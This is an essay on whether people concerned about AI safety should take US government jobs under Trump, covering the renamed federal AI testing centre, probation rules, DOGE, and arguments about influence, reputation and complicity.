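# Whether people concerned about AI safety should work for the US government under Trump

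## The government posts in question and how they changed in 2025

Since January 2025, people who worry about severe harm from advanced AI have had to decide whether to work for a US government whose leaders have turned against the language of AI safety. That February, a federal employee raised this choice with *Ask a career advisor*, a column from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find work with a large social benefit. The employee had spent almost four years on AI governance and policy, held no leadership position, and had doubted even before the change of president that the job allowed much influence. They were deciding whether to move sideways to the Department of Agriculture, spend a few years in the private or nonprofit sector, or "stay steadfast to my federal career until it is taken from me".

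### The centre and its powers

The main federal employer for people concerned above all with preventing severe harm from advanced AI is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

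Most of its work is testing. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, give the centre access before release so that its staff can test what the models can do. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists examples such as measuring how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software, or how much it can contribute to designing biological molecules. Staff also attack AI systems to expose their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Beyond testing, they write guidelines and voluntary standards and act as the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government.

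All of this depends on the companies' consent. Insurance Journal reported that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, but the institute had no regulatory power and its successors have none either. The centre can tell the developer and the rest of the government what it found, but if a company refuses to hand over a model, or releases one that did badly in testing, the centre cannot fine the company or hold the model back.

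That was still enough to attract safety researchers under Biden. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a March 2025 post on his blog Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote that most of the staff were people worried about catastrophic risks, as opposed to the "tech ethics" camp, which concentrates on matters such as algorithmic bias. They had reason to want these jobs, because few others outside the AI companies let a researcher examine a powerful model before its public release, and these came with direct contact with the officials who would have to respond if the model turned out to be dangerous.

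### Civil servants, appointees and people on probation

The risk of serving depends a good deal on the kind of post. Most federal workers are career civil servants, who normally stay when the presidency changes hands. Once established, they can appeal some dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that reviews personnel decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*.

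Political appointees have no such security. *Position Descriptions*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, says that the holder of a Schedule C post, one common type of political appointment, serves at the pleasure of whoever made the appointment and can lose the job at any time. OPM also says that career staff in policy posts, unlike political appointees, are not expected to support the president personally. Someone who fears looking like a supporter of the administration therefore has much more reason to worry about a political appointment than about a career job.

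Probationary employees, civil servants new to a post, fall between the other two groups in job security, though not in politics. *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details*, by OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell (2025), sets out the rule. In the competitive service, which covers ordinary federal jobs, an agency can dismiss people in their first year without giving them a right of appeal to the Board. In the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules, the period is generally two years. Experienced people can also be on probation, since a transfer or a promotion into management sometimes starts a new probationary period.

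Trump made probation harsher by executive order on 24 April 2025. Until then, probationary employees kept their jobs unless they were dismissed. *Initial Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods* (Ezell, 2025) states that anyone whose probation ends on or after 23 July 2025 will lose their job unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days of probation, that keeping them would benefit the federal service. A good researcher can therefore lose a post because a manager did nothing. The agency may also decline to certify someone for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, such as its own operational needs, and it no longer has to tell the employee what was wrong.

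A newer category, Schedule Policy/Career, covers career posts that influence policy. Only the president can put a post into it, according to OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career*, and people in these posts have weaker protection against dismissal than other civil servants. The category matters more to someone who drafts AI policy than to someone who runs tests.

The employee who wrote to 80,000 Hours had probably finished probation, unless a recent job change had restarted it. Almost everyone at the AI Safety Institute was still on probation because the institute had been operating for barely a year.

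### January to March 2025

Trump repealed Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required agencies to produce many evaluations and guidelines, and companies to give the government the results of red-team tests on certain high-risk models, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The repeal did not abolish the institute, but it ended the compulsory reporting, which made the institute's voluntary agreements more valuable.

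Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that obstructed that policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

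Kelly left the institute on 5 February. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head when Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. Nobody from the institute was invited. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the line that became famous, in which Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". What would win it, he said, was building power plants and chip factories.

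On 19 February Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its employees. The list included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, the programme that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios expected the cuts to gut the AI Safety Institute. They were part of a government-wide drive to dismiss probationary staff, associated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Axios could not establish whether the administration objected to the institute's work or had merely picked the people who were easiest to fire.

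Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some NIST employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not decided how many would go. Meyer (2025) went further in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, judging the institute "effectively done for".

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, including 42 in the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. NIST's AI Safety Institute may have lost some administrators among the other 31, but its researchers kept their jobs. Ball wrote on Hyperdimensional that week that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition".

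The reason the plan shrank is less clear, but a court ruling probably helped. The court had ruled that OPM broke the law by ordering agencies to fire probationary staff, and on 4 March OPM revised its guidance to leave the decision to each agency (Bravender, 2025, *Trump admin guidance leaves firings of 'probationary' staff up to agencies*). Anyone at the institute who resigned because of the February reports gave up a post that was safe, at least for the time being. But in late February those reports were the best information available, and colleagues at NIST had already heard that they were about to lose their jobs.

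### The new name and the new list of duties

Lutnick, who took over the Commerce Department in the same week as the reported cuts, did not sound as if he wanted to close the institute. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI. At an awards ceremony on 27 May he said that people wanted a place to find out whether a model had been checked and was safe. He then added, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, "we're not going to regulate it". Two days later Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its duties largely unchanged.

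By 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had for too long practised censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

Lutnick's statement is hard to accept as a description of the institute's work. The institute could not regulate anyone, and Ball had written in March that he knew of no document from it that he would call "woke". Ball was hardly a partisan opponent, since he later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as FedScoop reported. It seems more likely that Lutnick was objecting to the Biden administration's broad idea of AI safety, which covered misinformation and bias as well as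 catastrophe, and which the institute was associated with through its name.

The duties changed less than the rhetoric. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for capabilities that threaten national security, and write guidelines. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had fought the February cuts, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is still nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

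Still, two of the centre's tasks might make a safety-minded applicant hesitate. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not AI systems that escape human control, which many safety researchers worry about most. The centre was also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could mean arguing against rules that some of its recruits want.

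### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had asked for came out on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the White House text, begins with a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation", on the grounds that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy so early. The White House wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years. It also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risk.

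Later, the same text raises concerns that safety researchers share. The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including in cyberattacks and in making biological and nuclear weapons. It also told federal agencies, including the centre, to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers.

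Seventeen of the recommended actions name the centre, counting one on maintaining national security evaluations that appears twice. The centre leads only a handful, including testing frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, checking foreign models for backdoors, and studying Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In the others it is one of several agencies. For example, it is to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on interpretability, robustness and control. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) defines these as understanding how AI systems work, making them withstand attack, and ensuring that they stay under human control. Loss of control, which Lutnick left off his list of worries in June, therefore returned in July as a research topic, but not as something the centre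 was to test for before a release.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on frontier risks but observed that its value depended on what agencies did with it. Funding was also in doubt because the administration had proposed that spring to cut NIST's budget.

By December there was at least some hiring. On the 19th NIST announced that the centre had received "seventeen taskings" under the plan and would look for a wide range of AI experts to carry them out, as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit partners. Smith (2026) wrote in the trade press article *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the centre was scaling up its operations, though NIST did not use the word "expanding". NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* already advertised one job, for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco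 to design evaluations and test how AI systems behave in real use. The salary was $120,579 to $195,200, only US citizens could apply, and a newcomer to government would start on probation under the April rule.

The opening had closed by the end of September 2026, when NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of them hiring. The centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

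"Working for the Trump administration" thus covers very different jobs. A biologist on probation who tests models for weapons risks does the same work the institute did under Biden, but with less job security. A White House appointee has a say in policy but is expected to back the president. A career official with four years' service can be hard to dismiss but have little influence. These people would also give up different things to take their posts, and different people would fill the posts if they declined. Whether someone should work for the administration can therefore be answered only for a particular kind of person and post, compared with a particular alternative.

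## The case for serving, and who should do it

### Too few officials who understand AI

80,000 Hours told the federal employee who wrote to it in February 2025 that staying in government "could be worth it". Its reasons were that US policy might be the most important means of reducing catastrophic risks from AI in the near future, and that the government has few staff with a deep understanding of those risks, a shortage the political climate would probably worsen. The adviser said the employee's experience was valuable and that moving to the Department of Agriculture would waste much of it. But the adviser also told the employee not to stay if the job made them miserable, and suggested other employers, including the think tanks RAND and Brookings.

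When qualified people are scarce, each has more of what people in this field call counterfactual influence, the difference a person makes compared with whoever would otherwise have held the post. If several equally good candidates are waiting, the government loses little when someone resigns. In February 2025, someone who resigned might not have been replaced at all, because the administration had frozen hiring across the government. The freeze was over by November, according to Schneid's *DOGE disbanded* (2025), but the shortage may last longer. Elizabeth Linos, who teaches public management at Harvard, told Bogardus and Waldman for *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (2026) that the cuts of 2025 had made it harder to persuade talented young people to enter government.

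But rare expertise only helps if someone listens to it, and this employee already doubted that anyone did. A later career profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, gives two reasons why such a person might still be worth having in place. The first is that chances to change policy come suddenly and don't last. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, COVID-19 very quickly turned biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers. Someone who starts learning the subject after the crisis begins will usually be too late.

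The other reason is that good ideas are often easier to find than people who can carry them out. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising until 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. Rules on AI could go out of date in the same way and much faster. Officials who understand the technology can write rules that still make sense a year later, or at least notice when the rules no longer do.

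Neither reason supports taking any government job at all. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service post as a first step, because it takes so long to rise to a senior one. It recommends the civil service to people who are already fairly senior there, or who bring a lot of relevant experience from outside. A new graduate who takes a junior job in 2025 may still be junior when the important decisions are made. The employee with four years' service is a borderline case. I think the argument for staying is stronger than the argument for joining would have been, because they have already done the work of getting in.

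### Discretion, and what became of DOGE

Officials also have power when their orders are vague. A president announces an aim, and people further down decide which contracts to cancel and which exceptions to allow. When DOGE was at its height, a writer concerned about AI argued that its staff had unusual discretion because they were a small, young, technically able group working close to Musk and perhaps to Trump. The writer conceded that the large decisions probably came from above, but thought that staff who understood AI might spare a useful programme, such as the AI Safety Institute, when looking for cuts. If the White House ever wanted to do something unconventional about very powerful AI, it might also give the job to a loyal technical team instead of an ordinary agency.

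The writer proposed two ways to use this opening. Outsiders could meet with DOGE staff to give them accurate information about AI and its risks, which was legal, took few resources and was open to anyone who could get a meeting. Or people could join DOGE, which offered more influence but might ruin their reputation, depending on what DOGE did next. Both carried some risk of making AI safety look partisan, or of persuading officials that the US had to race ahead of its rivals.

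People who implement policy shape it, but it's doubtful that this would give safety-minded recruits influence over AI. The writer had no example of a DOGE employee who had changed a policy because of their own views, and one sceptic thought DOGE was mainly a pretext for firing anyone who got in Trump's way. If the sceptic was right, a safety-minded recruit would have had little discretion except over whom to fire.

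DOGE also did not last. Musk left at the end of May 2025 and fell out with Trump in public. Dozens of staff followed him, including the core leadership. In November Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and that OPM had absorbed most of its functions, but then wrote on social media that its principles were "alive and well" (Schneid). Two federal employees told Fortune (2025) in December that DOGE was still active in some form. Its charter expired on 4 July 2026, the date Trump had set at the start (Williams, 2026, *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*).

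Someone who joined DOGE to be near the president during an AI crisis would therefore have had to find another post within a year. In hindsight, talking to DOGE staff looks better than joining them. Some of them took influential jobs, including chief of the Office of Naval Research and chief technology officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, so a conversation in the spring of 2025 could have reached a future senior official with very little effort. It is unknown whether any such conversation changed anything.

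The argument from discretion favors jobs at agencies that are likely to outlast their current leaders. For instance, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips US companies may sell abroad and to whom, and its staff have to work out the details under any president.

### Access to an administration that ignores its opponents

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a different argument in *Support Your Local Collaborator* (2026), based on whose objections the administration listens to. He had been loosely involved in several campaigns to stop damaging government plans, usually in medicine or AI. In his experience, protests by liberals rarely worked. They could backfire, because officials enjoyed offending liberals and took the protests as a sign that they were on the right track. Objections from Republicans and Trump supporters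 sometimes worked.

He thinks this is because a supporter has a reputation for loyalty and can risk some of it by objecting. When a supporter calls a plan a mistake, officials can't dismiss the complaint as partisan, and they may owe the supporter a favour. An AI researcher who has been condemning the administration for two years might make the same complaint with better evidence and have no effect.

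Alexander's evidence is mostly his own experience. He also points to Trump's first term, when more such people served and they restrained the president more, and to the Food and Drug Administration, which refused to review a promising flu vaccine in February 2026 and then reversed itself. But he only assumes that a campaign caused the reversal, and the two terms differ in other ways, such as how much experience Trump had of getting around his advisers. I still find the general claim believable, since it would be odd if a president who prizes loyalty gave critics as much weight as loyalists, but it is much harder to say how often a loyal objector wins.

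The argument supports earning the trust of Republicans, which is a little different from working in government. The typical person Alexander had in mind endorsed Trump in 2024 and now works at a conservative think tank, pushing back on the administration's worst ideas. That person has access without being a federal employee, while a career scientist who tests models at NIST may have no standing with the White House. A federal job is only one way to earn Republicans' trust, and for many people probably not the best one.

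Alexander also wrote that successful movements often have a liberal branch and a conservative one, each of which lobbies when its own side is in power, and that this arrangement fails if the larger branch expels the smaller. On this view, a safety researcher who would never work for Trump can still help by not demanding that colleagues who deal with the administration denounce it in public. Alexander also responded to the charge that such colleagues are complicit in what the administration does.

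### Serving without a compromise

The people Alexander defended are often embarrassed by the administration they deal with. Dean Ball wrote for readers who might have no need to feel embarrassed. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published just after the November 2024 election and before he worked in the White House, Ball argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously.

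Ball complained that the Biden administration used every policy to pursue all of its other priorities. His example was NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, which told companies to consult environmental groups, civil society organisations and many others about equity and the planet before they released or used an AI system. The guidance was voluntary, but some state bills and laws cited it as a minimum standard. Ball thought that guidance this broad made serious technical work on catastrophic risk less likely. It had also convinced many Republicans that AI safety was a progressive cause, to the point that some wanted to abolish the AI Safety Institute.

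Ball thought a Republican administration could separate the two. If someone persuaded it that the largest risks deserved study, it might "hire good technical talent and let them cook", in partnership with the AI companies. He saw some reason for hope in the people around Trump. Musk had worried about AI for years, and Ivanka Trump had recommended *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays on the approach of superhuman AI. But Ball called this an opportunity rather than a prediction, and said it would take effort and probably compromise from a movement that leans left.

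Some of what Ball counted on came about. The AI Action Plan made roughly the trade he had described, removing the social causes from the guidance he had criticised but keeping the work on catastrophic risks. However, the plan came only after the February scare over mass dismissals at NIST, and Musk, one of Ball's expected links to the president, left within five months.

In 2024, Ball regarded catastrophic risk as a scientific concern that did not yet justify strict regulation. Someone who agrees with him could work at the centre without compromising their principles much. They would be doing focused technical work on the largest dangers, without the parts of the Biden agenda that they thought were a distraction. But an employee who wants binding rules on AI companies soon would be working for an administration that opposes such rules.

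### Who should serve

All four arguments apply to some people much more than others. The most specific attempt to identify those people is *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, posted in October 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Stein-Perlman (2025) copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 October, saying that he had not written it but knew the author, whom he did not name, and thought them reasonable. The author says they are a technical person, not a policy person, and that they talked to about seven people in policy and showed some of them a draft.

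*Considerations around career costs of political donations* points out that donations to candidates are public, so giving to a Democrat could later keep the donor out of a Republican administration. Many AI safety supporters want to give money to politicians who take the issue seriously, and these are often Democrats. The author had heard of someone who lost a fairly important political appointment because of $25 given to Hillary Clinton years earlier, and of many similar cases, all involving appointees. The author guessed that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made it about 20% harder to get in as a civil servant. Donations seemed to matter little for technical posts below leadership level.

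Commenters on Neyman's (2025) *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, which asked for money for a Democrat who had written an AI safety bill, disagreed about whether anybody checks donation records. Marcus Abramovitch said that nobody does. Dicentra replied that people currently in government had said that the administration was doing so, illegally, and Abramovitch then softened his claim a little. Both sides' reports are second-hand, but wrongly assuming that nobody checks is the worse mistake, because a $10 donation does almost nothing for the candidate and might lose the donor a job.

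The author thought that very few people needed to worry about any of this. He or she was 80% confident that between one and five very senior people with a deep knowledge of AI would have to take an important government role at some point, and found it hard to imagine a need for more than 40, about 5% of those qualified, while the government was still selective about whom it hired. In the author's view, most technical researchers should continue their research and feel free to donate.

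The author offered a quiz to find the exceptions, and advised anyone who scores 11 or more to avoid giving to Democrats and seriously consider joining the Trump administration straight away. One hypothetical quiz-taker is a fairly senior researcher over 30 who has worked for a large AI company and could probably get a security clearance. This person has also worked at an AI safety organisation and gave a small sum to Kamala Harris in 2024.

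| Answer | Points | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Could get a security clearance | +2 | 2 |
| Willing to work in the Trump administration | +3 | 5 |
| Works professionally with people of all political views | +1 | 6 |
| Reliable with email, meetings and commitments | +1 | 7 |
| Regularly produces good work | +1 | 8 |
| Has found creative solutions in confusing situations | +1 | 9 |
| At least two years in industry | +1 | 10 |
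| At least 30 years old | +1 | 11 |
| Somewhat senior | +1 | 12 |
| US citizen | +1 | 13 |
| Openly connected with AI safety | −1 | 12 |
| Has worked at a strongly AI safety-affiliated institution | −1 | 11 |
| Has donated to Democrats as an adult | −1 | 10 |
| Has donated to Clinton, Biden or Harris | −2 | 8 |
| Has donated to Democrats in the last four years | −1 | 7 |

This person would just pass if they had not donated to Harris. The donation counts three times and subtracts four points, twice as many as working openly in AI safety. To get back to 11, they would need to be much more senior or much more Republican. Leading an organisation adds three points, and a 3% chance of one day running an important government research centre adds two.

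The numbers are one person's rules of thumb, and nobody has tested them against what happened to real applicants. Sometimes one reviewer told the author that the bar for an item was too high and another said it was too low. The author took this as a sign that they had balanced the views well, but it could equally mean that nobody knows where the bar should be. The author also admitted that some factors should be multiplied instead of added. Citizenship, for example, is worth one point, but most federal jobs require it, so a foreigner who scored 15 would still be ineligible for them. Willingness to serve is worth only three points, so a sufficiently senior person could pass while refusing to work for Trump.

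The quiz also gives one score for very different jobs. Our researcher's seven points might be a fair warning to anyone seeking a White House appointment, where officials examine donations and public statements. But the score probably understates the researcher's chances of getting a technical job at the centre, given what the author had heard about such posts.

Regardless of the scoring, the author of the post thought that researchers who stay out of politics in case they are offered a government job one day misunderstand how such jobs arise. Nearly everyone the author knew who had landed a good government role had first become known in policy circles, which takes six months to a year and can fit around another job. Ball, whom people often cite as an outsider brought in for his ideas, had written a great deal about policy and worked at several conservative or free-market institutions. Researchers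 who keep a clean donation record but do none of this will probably never be offered a role.

### Whether people who fit in can still object

A critic could accept all of this and still worry about the kind of person the quiz selects. It awards up to eight points for political and cultural affinity: two for being excited about Trump's agenda, two for being a Republican at heart, two for understanding and respecting Republican culture, and one each for fitting in and having connections. It has no question about whether the applicant has ever told a superior they were wrong. An administration that hired on this basis might get AI experts who never use their expertise to disagree.

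The selection also begins long before anyone is hired. A person who hopes for an appointment has reason to avoid certain donations, then certain public statements, and perhaps, after a few years, certain opinions. One commenter on the LessWrong post defended strategic silence to get a policy job but thought the world would be worse if everyone censored themselves to the degree that Washington careers reward.

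The researcher in the example scored none of the eight affinity points and still reached 11 before the donation was counted. So people who are merely competent, willing and politically quiet can pass the quiz. But after the Harris donation lowers the score to seven, someone without exceptional seniority can make up the difference only with an existing security clearance, a well-placed spouse, later donations to Republicans or affinity points. As a result, the people most likely to have doubts about Trump have to show the most enthusiasm for him.

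How much this matters depends on the post. 80,000 Hours notes that the White House expects all its staff to advance the administration's policies, including those they disagree with. An appointee there can argue in private before a decision but has to support it afterwards or leave. At the testing centre, dissent may only mean reporting that a model can help someone make a biological weapon when the company and the White House would prefer to hear that it can't. That takes some courage, especially on probation, but a scientist can do it without being known as a Trump loyalist.

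For appointees the worry is serious, and Alexander in effect agrees with it. His loyal objectors have influence because they object rarely, and each objection uses up some of officials' trust. Many who served in Trump's first term eventually reached their limit, denounced him in public, and lost their access for good. Alexander says their replacements owed their positions to never disagreeing about anything. A safety-minded appointee can expect to win a few arguments at most, and so should decide before taking the job which ones are worth having. They should also keep another job within reach, because it is much harder to object to a boss when you can't afford to quit.

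## The case against serving

People who advise against working for Trump tend to treat four separate worries as one. They worry that the job will ruin the employee's reputation, damage the reputation of AI safety, make the employee complicit in what the administration does, and keep the employee from doing more good elsewhere. These worries apply to different people. A biologist who tests models at the centre may risk almost none of her reputation but spend years on work that matters less than what she could do for a state legislature. A famous researcher with a White House title might lose the trust of half of Congress, even if he would be hard to replace.

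### The employee's reputation

Even the writer who wanted safety-minded people to influence DOGE conceded that joining it could "ruin your personal credibility", depending on what DOGE went on to do. That risk was hard to assess in advance, because a recruit in early 2025 could see only DOGE's record so far, but colleagues would later judge the recruit by everything it did afterwards. Resigning would limit the damage to the recruit's reputation but wouldn't undo it.

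Losing credibility would harm more than the recruit's career. Most politicians and journalists can't check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so they have to trust the expert who says it does. If they suspect she is saying what her boss wants to hear, she becomes much less useful.

In WIRED's March 2025 article *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, an unnamed researcher complained that many AI researchers had cozied up to Republicans to keep their influence. The researcher hoped they would realise that these Republicans were "face-eating leopards who only care about power". This is one person's opinion, but it applied to anyone who sought access, whether or not they took a job.

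Dean Ball's experience suggests that the damage is survivable, at least for some. After his time in the White House he strongly criticised a 2026 executive order on AI, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported his opinion alongside those of other policy specialists. But Ball had made the case for Republican leadership on AI risk before he got the job, so it would be hard to accuse him of changing his views to suit his employer. That accusation would be easier to make against someone who had spent years calling for strict regulation, though less so against a career scientist, because civil servants are supposed to work for presidents they didn't vote for.

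### The reputation of AI safety

80,000 Hours lists three ways government work on AI could accidentally do harm. An official might politicise AI safety by tying it to one ideological camp, give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't, or suppress technology that would have been very beneficial. The list applies to government work under any president. 80,000 Hours adds that a bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report.

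AI safety was already political before Trump returned, which weakens the worry about politicisation. In 2024 Republican senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies about AI fellows whom the Biden administration had brought in from outside organisations. He suspected them of shaping policy for their organisations' funders (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* presented the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in government, as an example of the hidden influence of effective altruism. Many AI safety researchers come from this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. If safety researchers worked for Biden and then refused to work for Trump, Cruz would have better grounds for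 his suspicion.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks AI policy organisations lose credibility when they rush to align themselves with Republicans. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, he writes that many of them concluded in late 2024 that transformative AI might arrive during Trump's term, and rewrote their proposals to talk about beating China and securing American leadership. Leicht argues that the period just after an election is about the worst time to do this, since everyone else is also looking for favour and the motive is obvious. Republican officials remember what an organisation was saying a year earlier, and although they may have regarded it as a fairly neutral source of expertise before, they now see it as a rather unskilled political actor.

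The conversion also makes Democrats trust the organisation less, since they will want to undo whatever they associate with Trump. Leicht thinks the most likely result is the worst one, in which the organisation fails to change Republican policy but looks so right-wing in the attempt that Democrats reject it too. He also worries about helping the administration defend bad policy. AI policy groups had talked for months about winning the race with China, and the administration then used the same language to justify scrapping Biden's restrictions on chip exports, which most of those groups wanted to keep.

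Someone who expects superhuman AI by 2028 might reply that the Democrats' opinion in 2029 is irrelevant. Leicht accepts that such a person could dismiss most of his argument, but doubts that learning to "speak Republican" would achieve much in three years. He also doesn't object to groups whose views already fit the administration's, such as those that have long worried about Chinese competition.

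Leicht's argument is about organisations and only partly applies to individuals. When an organisation changes its message, anyone can compare its new public documents with the old ones. A civil servant who keeps testing models under a new president hasn't adopted new views by doing so. The argument applies much better to a prospective appointee who suddenly professes enthusiasm for Trump's agenda, and to a well-known safety organisation that encourages its staff to do the same.

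False reassurance is a more serious problem for people at the centre. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on cuts to the staff who deal with biological risks from AI. Three experts said the people involved in the work had included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. A White House official did not address questions about the staffing but said the commitment to the issue was "clear and ongoing". That statement would have sounded more convincing if the team had included a respected biosecurity researcher, even one whom nobody listened to. The presence of good scientists at the centre can reassure people in the same way. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders know that these scientists are testing the models but not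 what they found.

Still, the biodefence case also supports serving. If the alternative is a junior fellow who can't read the classified material, a qualified person could make a very large difference. The risk of false reassurance is greatest when the expert has a title but little else, and applicants can ask what authority and staff they would have before accepting.

### Three kinds of complicity

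Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. A federal employee can do this by working on a harmful policy, by strengthening the administration through good work on something else, or by letting it benefit from their reputation.

Working on a harmful policy is the easiest kind of harm to recognise and often the easiest to avoid. A safety researcher who helped the Pentagon use AI to spy on Americans would be directly responsible for some of that spying. 80,000 Hours says there is "significant potential for harm" at the Defense Department and has recommended few jobs there. The problem is milder at the centre, whose duties include opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome. An employee who thinks those rules would prevent a catastrophe could reasonably refuse to help oppose them, and most of the testing staff would probably never have to.

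Good work on something else is harder to judge. In 2025 a federal employee in a policy role asked Sigal Samuel, an advice columnist at Vox, whether to quit. The employee strongly disagreed with the administration and didn't want to be complicit, but was doing "good and valuable work in my particular lane". Nobody had asked this person to do anything wrong. The worry is that a government that does some things well gains support and power, which it then uses for the things it does badly.

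How much this matters depends on one's view of the administration. Early in Trump's second term, an effective altruist who wrote anonymously for fear of reprisals argued that the Republican Party was no longer substantially committed to democracy. The writer thought the United States was probably entering democratic backsliding and might end up with unfair elections and civil liberties for only some people. On this view, an official who makes the state more capable is helping a government that voters may find hard to remove. In a related discussion, one participant feared that if AI matching humans at most tasks arrived under Trump, close ties between AI companies and the security services could make a dictatorship possible.

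Others in these discussions rejected the premise. One did not expect Trump to defy a court order or seek a third term, and thought voters held officials accountable through the president's power to fire them. Another took the threat to democracy seriously, but expected the United States to remain somewhat less dictatorial than China even in the worst case, and thought a Chinese victory in the AI race could also be terrible. These are disagreements about facts and forecasts, and someone who agrees with the sceptics has little reason to feel complicit for doing routine testing.

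The anonymous writer also feared that people would fall silent, and that effective altruists might give up important work on global health to keep their influence over AI. The administration could attack such work as unpatriotic. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that silence has already done harm. It says that because effective altruists rarely discuss partisan politics in public, they take it less seriously than they should, and research that depends on understanding the government doesn't get done. For example, DOGE's cuts to foreign aid surprised most of the movement, even though it cares a great deal about such aid. The paper still says that most effective altruists should remain nonpartisan.

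A government job makes this worse, but only for the person who holds it. An official at the centre may have to keep quiet about aid cuts. The official's friends at a malaria charity don't have to, unless they decide that criticism would endanger the official's access. The anonymous writer was worried that people would make that decision, but a movement can keep criticising the cuts while some of its members work for Trump.

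Officials can lend their names to a government without doing any harmful work themselves. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, law professor David Luban describes two moral risks of staying in a government one finds abhorrent. Officials may get used to wrongdoing and stop recognising it, and they may make it look normal to colleagues who see a decent person "going about business as usual". Luban's cases are two lawyers who stayed in their jobs in Nazi Germany and could each claim to have lessened some evils. Newland (2021), a career lawyer in the Justice Department for the first two years of Trump's first term, recognised the same dilemma in her own position, though she stressed that the administration was not at all equivalent to the Nazi regime. For AI safety, the normalising effect is probably small for an unknown engineer but considerable for a scientist whose appointment makes the news.

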